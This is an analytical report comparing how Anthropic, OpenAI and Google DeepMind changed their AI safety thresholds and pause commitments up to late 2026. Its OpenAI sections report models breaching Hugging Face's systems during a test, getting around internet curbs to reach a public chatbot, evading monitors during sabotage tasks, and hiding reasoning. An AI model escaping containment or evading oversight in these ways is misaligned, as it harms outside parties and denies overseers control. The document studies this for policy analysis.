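Seven changes loosened thresholds and six tightened them, which is close to even, and dividing up the changes differently would alter the totals. Which thresholds changed is more informative. Three of the seven, all made in 2026, loosened a threshold that Anthropic's newest model was approaching, or that outsiders thought it might be approaching: the removal of AI R&D-4, the narrower definition of help with new weapons, and the second baseline for automated research. Most of the stricter changes concerned abilities that models did not have at the time. The sabotage threshold is the main exception, because it could plausibly apply to systems already in use. If a company were revising its thresholds only because it had learned more, it would be expected to tighten them about as often as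 it loosened them when a model was approaching.

The table gives a verdict on each revision. "High" confidence means the published texts nearly settle the matter, and "low" means unpublished results could easily reverse the verdict.

| Revision | Same danger? | Different verdict on an existing model? | Results in view? | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: self-copying becomes a checkpoint | Yes | No | No model was close | Level raised early; not a relocation | High |
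| March 2025: automated research split, CBRN-4 added | Yes for the split; CBRN-4 was new | No | No sign of it | Refinement and addition | High |
| February 2026: AI R&D-4 removed | Yes for runaway progress; sabotage got its own threshold | Possibly, for Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Relocation for runaway progress; probably stricter on sabotage | Moderate |
| April 2026: automated R&D reworded | Yes | Probably not | Unclear | Refinement | Moderate |
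| May 2026: novel weapons narrowed to scarce expertise | Mostly | Possibly, for Claude Mythos 5 | Probably | Possible relocation | Low |
| July 2026: second baseline added | Yes | Not by Anthropic's estimates | Probably | Loosened; relocation not shown | Low |

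## Whether Anthropic changed what crossing a threshold requires

A developer can leave a threshold unchanged and still change what it does when a model reaches it. The town in the flood plan could keep the mark on the riverbank but rewrite its instructions, so that staff publish a report when the water reaches the mark instead of closing the barrier. The mark would still be accurate, but the town would be less safe. The fourth condition of the specification test is that action follows when a model reaches the stated level, so readers who compare only the wording of thresholds can miss an important change.

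Anthropic has twice changed what crossing a threshold requires. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for models at the weapons threshold, and in February 2026 it gave up its general promise to pause if its protections were not ready.

### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

ASL-3 requires Anthropic to protect a model's weights from theft. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic limited the promise to "basic" insiders, meaning people with no access to the systems that process the weights. The standard no longer covered anyone who could request temporary access to those systems or who already had access, such as an engineer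 who worked with them every day.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not call for this protection. The weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For automated research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI, which doesn't require theft.

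The point about sabotage is sound, but the argument about weapons is weaker. An insider who published the weights would give many people an unguarded model at once, and Anthropic couldn't recall the copies the way it can fix a jailbreak. Outsiders also couldn't check how few employees were involved, because Anthropic did not define "systems that process model weights" in the policy or say how many people could request access to them. Readers have since argued about whether "insiders" includes staff at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models.

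Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" in its public log. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) the day after Claude Opus 4 launched. He welcomed the new protections but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements".

Karnofsky's later account, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives this complaint some support. He recalls that staff disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some believed it required that even skilled engineers with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others understood it as a lower standard that excluded sophisticated insiders, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that one even without its limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The May revision therefore settled a real ambiguity,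 but just before the deadline and in favour of the reading that Anthropic could meet.

### The promise to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to protect them. If a model passed the next safety level during training, staff would immediately lock down access to its weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

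The 2023 policy had one exception based on what others did. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. It would loosen them only in consultation with governments.

Later versions made a pause less likely. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic might block some of the model's answers, for example, or keep its weights on an isolated network. If no such measure worked, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater ability until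 the security was in place.

Williams and Freund note that the second version of the policy also broadened the exception for competitors. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's policy always contained similar language. That is true only loosely, because the earlier exception concerned a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, which is much rarer than a careless competitor.

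### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to advance the industry-wide recommendations by example, research and lobbying, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The July 2026 version keeps this division, which the table summarises.

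| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threats | Make the same case for well-resourced groups, probably with security against theft by states |
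| Misaligned AI | Report on its systems' abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk | Make a strong case that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated R&D | Pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of AI development, test alignment and safeguards, and publish reviewed Risk Reports | Make a strong case that covers top-tier states, malicious employees and the AI's own goals |

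The two columns are similar for known weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ most for automated research, where Anthropic says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

Protection against insiders shows how separating Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to developers can weaken a duty. In May 2025, Anthropic said ASL-3 didn't have to protect against people with access to the weights, but that it would strengthen protections against them as it prepared for higher security levels. In the 2026 versions, it recommends that developers at the automated R&D threshold be able to stop even malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for worrying behaviour. This could catch a thief, but it is less demanding than committing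 to make a strong argument that insiders can't do catastrophic harm.

Anthropic lists many of its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it has missed it. By April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching its ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both are real steps, though starting a research project is much easier than achieving the security it is meant to produce.

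### When Anthropic would still delay

The current policy requires Anthropic to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors. The requirement applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross the automated R&D threshold.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If the company has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
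- **Every competitor is careful.** If the company has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their protections.

If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

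Neither duty applies when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. Karnofsky seems to think this is the current situation, because he writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity. Crossing a weapons threshold can't trigger either duty. A model that could replace the world's leading virologists would call for stronger protections under Anthropic's plan, but the policy would not require the company to delay the model unless it had also crossed the automated R&D threshold.

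In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. It described this as a clarification, since the policy had never prevented it from pausing. A pause remains possible, but the addition sets no condition that would require one, so readers could not use it to show that Anthropic had broken its word by carrying on. Williams and Freund also found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even the commitments it makes regardless of competitors.

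### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's main defence is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those with the weakest would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. It wrote in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

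This argument works only if Anthropic's influence lowers the risk from other developers by more than Anthropic's own models add. Suppose Anthropic's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and other developers' models would add 8 without the influence of Anthropic's research and example. If that influence cuts the 8 to 5, the total is 7 points if Anthropic carries on and 8 if it pauses and loses its influence, so pausing makes the world less safe. If it cuts the 8 only to 7, the total is 9 if Anthropic carries on and 8 if it pauses, so the company should pause. Nobody has measured this influence, and a company that wants to carry on has a motive to rate it highly.

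Any developer can use other companies' models as an excuse for its own, so Anthropic refused in 2023 to accept that argument. METR was more flexible. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, it suggested that a developer might in some scenarios continue its work if its rivals' work was unacceptably risky and it had exhausted other remedies, but that it should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

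Anthropic has kept part of that idea. If it judges that the risk from the industry is high, and it justifies carrying on by comparing itself with competitors, it must explain the comparison in a Risk Report and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

### Whether an honest policy is better than a broken promise

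Karnofsky defends the change on different grounds. He thinks the old policy was badly designed, not that today's models pose a high catastrophic risk or that Anthropic had only just learned how weak regulation would be. People understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers at the higher thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic points out that, according to the research organisation RAND, the highest grade of security for model weights is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

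He also thinks that impossible goals motivate people poorly. Preparing for ASL-3 gave staff a hard but achievable target, whereas preparing for ASL-4 left them choosing between long shots and gradual improvements. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the abilities that would trigger a pause, although he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

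Karnofsky doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone. He expects that if Anthropic stopped while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous, it would look alarmist, and rivals would gain money and staff. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has a private document describing them, but he doesn't think he could turn them into a reliable public rule.

Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion more reluctantly. They see three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it but use the exception for competitors, or drop it and explain why. They prefer an open change because Anthropic would have been tempted to understate its own contribution to the risk in order to use the exception. But they also think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, it started from strong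 protections and could lower them if competitors were careless, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead.

Honesty is a good reason to withdraw a promise that a company doesn't intend to keep, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic offered so little in its place. Williams and Freund suggest inexpensive commitments that Anthropic could have made by itself without having to fall behind its competitors, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level.

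### Whether the duties loosened as they came due

Critics say Anthropic tends to make demanding promises about distant models and relax them as those models arrive. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), written on the day Opus 4 launched, the journalist Garrison Lovely accepted that companies should update their policies but wanted them to distinguish clarifying a detail from abandoning a promise. Anthropic rejected his suggestion that it could change its commitments at any time, and pointed to its formal process for changing them.

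The dates of the May 2025 change fit the criticism well. Anthropic narrowed one of the ASL-3 duties on May 14, and the duties came due on May 22. The company had been preparing for ASL-3 since 2023, so it had plenty of time to decide whether engineers with access to the weights were in scope. It may have sincerely concluded that they added little to the risk, but the timing gave outsiders little chance to challenge that conclusion before the launch.

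The February 2026 rewrite is different because the duty to protect against states did not yet apply. Anthropic had not found that any model had reached the thresholds expected to require that protection. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, three months before the company first activated ASL-3. He wanted it to happen much faster, and argues that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent other companies a worse signal.

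These dates show that Anthropic did not rewrite the policy to get one model released, but they support a broader version of the criticism. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels because it did not expect to be able to meet their requirements alone. It kept the ASL-3 duties, which it found practical to meet, and withdrew the ones that could have stopped its work. Karnofsky does not believe any leading company will pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. If he is right, the old promise was never good evidence of what Anthropic would do at a danger level.

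Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the automated R&D threshold. Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required, at minimum, security against theft by states. Anthropic has since redefined that threshold, so the November finding doesn't establish that the old duty would have applied, though it shows how soon such a duty could have become burdensome.

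### Who can change the policy, and what they must disclose

Anthropic's board still decides on changes to the policy, though it must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April 2026, Anthropic allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, but the Trust cannot veto changes to the policy. Anthropic's commitment to public notice is slightly weaker than in 2023 and 2025, when it promised to publish changes before they took effect. It can now publish them on the day they take effect.

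Laws have begun to require developers to disclose changes to their safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement to publish material changes. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a change log explaining how and why they updated their framework, and give the EU's AI Office the updated version within five business days.

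None of these rules was in force when Anthropic changed the security standard in May 2025. They also may not cover every later change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic addresses its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic weakened a voluntary promise without materially changing that framework, it might not have to justify the change. Where the rules do apply, they still allow a developer to weaken a promise if it explains the change.

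### Whether the line still marks a danger

A threshold can describe a real danger whatever the developer does about it. A model that could help a novice make a weapon would be dangerous whether or not its developer had promised to stop at that threshold. Similarly, the definition of high blood pressure doesn't depend on whether patients accept treatment.

Separating the description of risk from the duty to act on it may make the description more accurate. Karnofsky says that a Risk Report should state the current level of risk, without the company having to prove that it has met a standard. If a finding no longer forces a pause, staff have less reason to avoid making it. The November announcement is consistent with this, since the finding did not automatically require Anthropic to stop, but nobody can know whether the company would have made the same finding under the old rules.

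But when a finding requires little of the company, outsiders also learn less from it about how seriously the company takes the danger. As Williams and Freund argue, a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and a report in which it calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release won't have the same effect. A company that carries on past a threshold may believe that the danger is small, or that it is large but stopping would make things worse. The company behaves the same way in both cases, so someone who follows Andreessen's advice to watch what people do can't tell which it believes.

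The answer therefore depends on the threshold. The threshold for known weapons still functions fully as a danger level, because Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. The threshold for automated research is now closer to a description with reporting duties. It would regain much of its force if either Anthropic were clearly ahead or all its competitors proved careful, and Anthropic then delayed a model as it has promised.

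## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set and changed their thresholds

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of its framework, while its two main rivals, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had published four and two. The rivals' revisions help show whether Anthropic's way of changing thresholds is unique to it. OpenAI has found that one of its models reached its highest danger level for cyberattacks, a harm for which Anthropic has no threshold.

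### OpenAI's four levels of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels of risk (Low, Medium, High and Critical) in four categories: cyberattack, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI planned to score every model both with and without its safeguards. It would release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that score was High or lower.

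OpenAI called the levels speculative and expected to refine them. It illustrated the rules with a hypothetical model that reached High in persuasion. In the example, OpenAI holds the model back, adds safeguards until the score falls to Medium, and has outsiders audit the result before release.

### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the High and Critical levels and cut the categories to three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

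The table shows the main changes. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Ability | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make a known weapon | High | High, compared with the tools of 2021 | Similar level, more exact |
| Helping anyone at all make a known weapon | Critical | No separate level, so High | Loosened |
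| Helping an expert create a new threat | High, or Critical if highly dangerous | Critical if highly dangerous | Loosened |
| Writing zero-day exploits without human help | Critical if "across all software projects" | Critical if in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tightened |
| Automating AI research | Critical if fully autonomous | Critical if superhuman, or if progress is five times as fast as in 2024 | Loosened |
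| Surviving and copying itself | Critical | A subject for research | Threshold removed |
| Persuasion | High and Critical levels | Handled under other policies | Thresholds removed |

A model that could guide someone with no scientific training through making a known weapon would have been rated Critical under OpenAI's 2023 rules, and OpenAI would have had to stop improving it until safeguards lowered the score. Under the 2025 rules it would be rated High, so OpenAI could keep developing it under tighter security and release it with safeguards.

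OpenAI raised the level for automated research even further. In 2023, its example of a Critical ability was finding and confirming, without human help, a way to train models with half the computing power. The 2025 version requires a superhuman research agent or a fivefold acceleration lasting several months. OpenAI's example of that acceleration is progressing by one model generation in four weeks, which implies that the same progress would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A developer that did it in 10 weeks would have doubled its pace, which is the rate in Anthropic's threshold. It would still have to move 2.5 times faster to reach OpenAI's fivefold rate.

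OpenAI also has an earlier level for research, called High. A model reaches it if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At this level, OpenAI requires only tighter security.

These changes mostly concerned the same dangers as before, and they don't seem to have changed how any existing model was classified. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. This means it raised several levels before its models reached them, as Anthropic did with self-copying in October 2024. OpenAI did expect its models to become dangerous soon, so it had a motive to loosen the thresholds they would reach first. Its models first reached the thresholds for known weapons and cyberattack, and OpenAI had not clearly loosened either.

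The framework also became harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they played no practical part in its work, although Medium had been the highest score at which it would release a model. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, defends the lower levels because they let readers compare models on a scale. Without them, a model can become much more capable with no change in its published grade.

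OpenAI also stopped requiring a Medium score for release. It had come to think that repeating capability tests on a model with safeguards was a flawed way to judge the safeguards. This is reasonable, since a model that refuses a test question may still answer after a jailbreak. But the new rule requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and has no pass mark. OpenAI replaced its 2023 promise of independent audits with a plan to involve outside testers when it thinks a release warrants it and they are available.

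### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added it

In 2023, OpenAI described a model at the Critical level for persuasion as one that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. It called this "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In 2025, it decided that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It still bans using its products for political manipulation and investigates influence campaigns.

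A tool for controlling countries could easily cause harm on the scale that OpenAI requires. OpenAI's decision to remove the persuasion category is easier to defend under its criterion that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because persuasion usually works slowly and people can respond to it. OpenAI had not reported a model at High in persuasion, so the removal did not exempt any model known to have reached that level.

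Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). OpenAI (2026) later covered harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document about its legal obligations in California and the European Union. That two leading developers disagreed in 2025 about whether to include a whole category of risk suggests that the thresholds don't simply mark where danger begins.

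### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless, because weaker safeguards at OpenAI make less difference if attackers can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival limits how much OpenAI can weaken its own, but OpenAI could meet it by being slightly more careful than the least careful company.

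Like the similar exception Anthropic had adopted six months earlier, the clause changes the developer's duties but not the threshold. When OpenAI released its first Critical model, it argued that the safeguards were sufficient and did not rely on the clause.

### From precaution to finding

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice make a weapon, but it acted as a precaution, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. OpenAI had announced its preparations in June, while its models were still approaching the threshold.

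OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. This was probably also a precaution, because the company was already assuming in December 2025 that new models could be High, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief. It also rated a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, met the Critical threshold. It paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that the model met the threshold.

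Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

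The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's published examples were one browser and one operating system. Because "many" is vague, OpenAI could have argued that these were too few, but it treated the threshold as crossed. It could have rejected that finding more easily under the 2023 wording, which required exploits across all software, although a model could also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on its own.

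The rating was a burden for OpenAI, but it also reflected skill at finding flaws, which the company could sell. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its second Critical model, to selected security customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model had helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown.

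### What the Critical rating required

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another online critique, pointed out that the framework did not specify those safeguards in advance.

OpenAI worked out much of its response during the weeks it was unsure about Astra. It isolated the model more strictly, monitored all its work with tools and trained it to refuse more harmful requests. By September 1 it judged the safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. It slowed some work on Astra but never had to stop all of it.

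This was faster than the framework's wording might suggest, and the company that wrote the standard also decided that it had met it. Some of the evidence was encouraging, as Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers and other safeguards would still need to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release also weakened the company's case by reporting that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks. OpenAI had seen this behavior mainly in tests designed to provoke it, and found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

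### Whether a threshold or an incident caused the pauses

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026. In July, during a test of hacking skills, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, is training by trial and reward.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | Cause |
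|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Incident |
| August 7 | Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | Threshold |
| Announced August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until August 28 | Both |
| September, until October 1 | All training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Incident |

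In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both the breach and the doubts about Astra as reasons for the August slowdown. Two weeks later, OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the breach alone. Only the August 7 pause followed from a threshold as the inventors of if-then commitments had intended.

The September pause, which covered the most work, began after a model in training that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that staff manually stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI said its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, relied on the assumption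 that the model could not reach the internet. The pause began because that assumption had failed, and did not depend on a new judgment of the model's abilities.

The Hugging Face breach also revealed a weakness in the thresholds. OpenAI later recreated the test conditions for Sol, which it had rated High. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of the trials. Astra, the more capable model, never did so in this test, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that capability alone doesn't determine danger.

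OpenAI had anticipated in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills might escape its restrictions. At the High threshold, however, the framework required protections against a misaligned model only for large-scale use inside the company, and the breach happened in a different setting. OpenAI acknowledged that before the breach it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools.

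### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On August 18, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connected this to models that were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The timing resembles critics' description of a developer that reconsiders its danger levels once its models reach them.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But it rated Astra Critical under the existing wording, two weeks after announcing that it would rewrite the framework. Anthropic did much the same in November with automated research. Neither company used a revision to avoid its most important finding of 2026.

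The changes OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) mainly concern how it handles models. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. During research, it relies most on isolation and monitoring, then relies more on the model's alignment as it gains access to real systems. OpenAI also held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

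These reviews make the old thresholds less important, because a model can face strict controls without crossing any of them. OpenAI requires monitoring for training and tests with tools if a model is at least as capable as Sol. A named model is a more concrete standard than a phrase such as "removes existing bottlenecks", but OpenAI still has to decide how to compare new models with Sol.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

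Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They mark abilities that may create a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer does nothing to reduce it. The company also sets lower alert thresholds for its early-warning tests. When a model reaches one, it may be approaching a critical level, and staff check the safeguards.

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattack and AI research, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a library of AI policies. Version 2.0, from February 2025, added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides aims that its developers did not intend. By November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation among the main categories but no longer included autonomy.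 All three companies had by then stopped treating an AI's ability to operate or copy itself independently as a separate main threshold, although each still studied related dangers.

Google DeepMind already reviewed a safety case before releasing a model that had reached a relevant critical level. In September 2025, version 3.0 extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, since such models might cause harm before anyone outside the company could use them.

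Google DeepMind also "sharpened" the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. This may have made the definitions more exact, or it may have raised the levels so that they covered only the worst threats. The company said it continued to apply protections before a model reached a critical level. In April 2026, version 3.1 of its framework added tracked capability levels for less extreme risks, which suggests that the critical levels alone had left a gap.

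*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, supports the new levels and a higher security standard. But it criticizes the governance section as thin and the company for still relying on its own judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025 but not the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports the same result for that later and more capable model. An early warning is supposed to provide a long interval between the alert and the critical level. The same interval would also appear if Google DeepMind had raised the critical level in the meantime, and it did sharpen its definitions between the two models. A reader would need both models' scores and both definitions to tell these explanations apart.

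### The three questions applied to both companies

The table applies the questions used for Anthropic's revisions.

| Revision | Same danger? | Different verdict on an existing model? | Results in view? | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion removed | Yes | None reported | No sign of it | Removed early; relocation not shown | Moderate |
| OpenAI, April 2025: levels raised for weapons and research | Yes | No | Possibly | Loosened early; not a relocation | Moderate |
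| OpenAI, April 2025: Critical level lowered for cyberattack | Yes | No | No sign of it | Tightened | High |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: definitions sharpened | Probably | Unclear | Probably, for cyberattack | Refinement or relocation | Low |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: manipulation added | New to the framework | No sign of it | Unclear | Addition | High |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: tracked levels added | Less extreme harms | Critical levels unaffected | Unclear | Addition | Moderate |

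OpenAI loosened its thresholds earlier, relative to its models' capabilities, than Anthropic did when it removed AI R&D-4. This makes OpenAI's change less suspicious, but OpenAI has also had fewer occasions to change its thresholds. The planned rewrite will be a harder test because OpenAI will write it knowing that two models are Critical.

### How far the companies' levels agree

METR compared 12 developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed capability thresholds among the elements they share. Developers that share this element could still treat the same model differently. For known weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's 2025 policy used the online resources available in 2023. OpenAI's baseline is stricter if better tools made the task easier between those years.

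The companies differ most on cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among its member companies on the main cyber thresholds. Anthropic is a member, but Astra's hacking ability would not have crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy if Anthropic had built the model.

OpenAI has since proposed limits that would apply to every developer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards for how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The proposal already allows for raising the limits as safety methods improve.

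OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, which falls to 5 if the probability improves to one in five. Perplexity is more precise than the word "significantly" in Anthropic's policy, but it measures skill at prediction rather than any particular danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code.

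OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor a model. It has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Astra was already harder to monitor than its predecessor, so strict criteria of this kind could have delayed its release, which the existing framework allowed.
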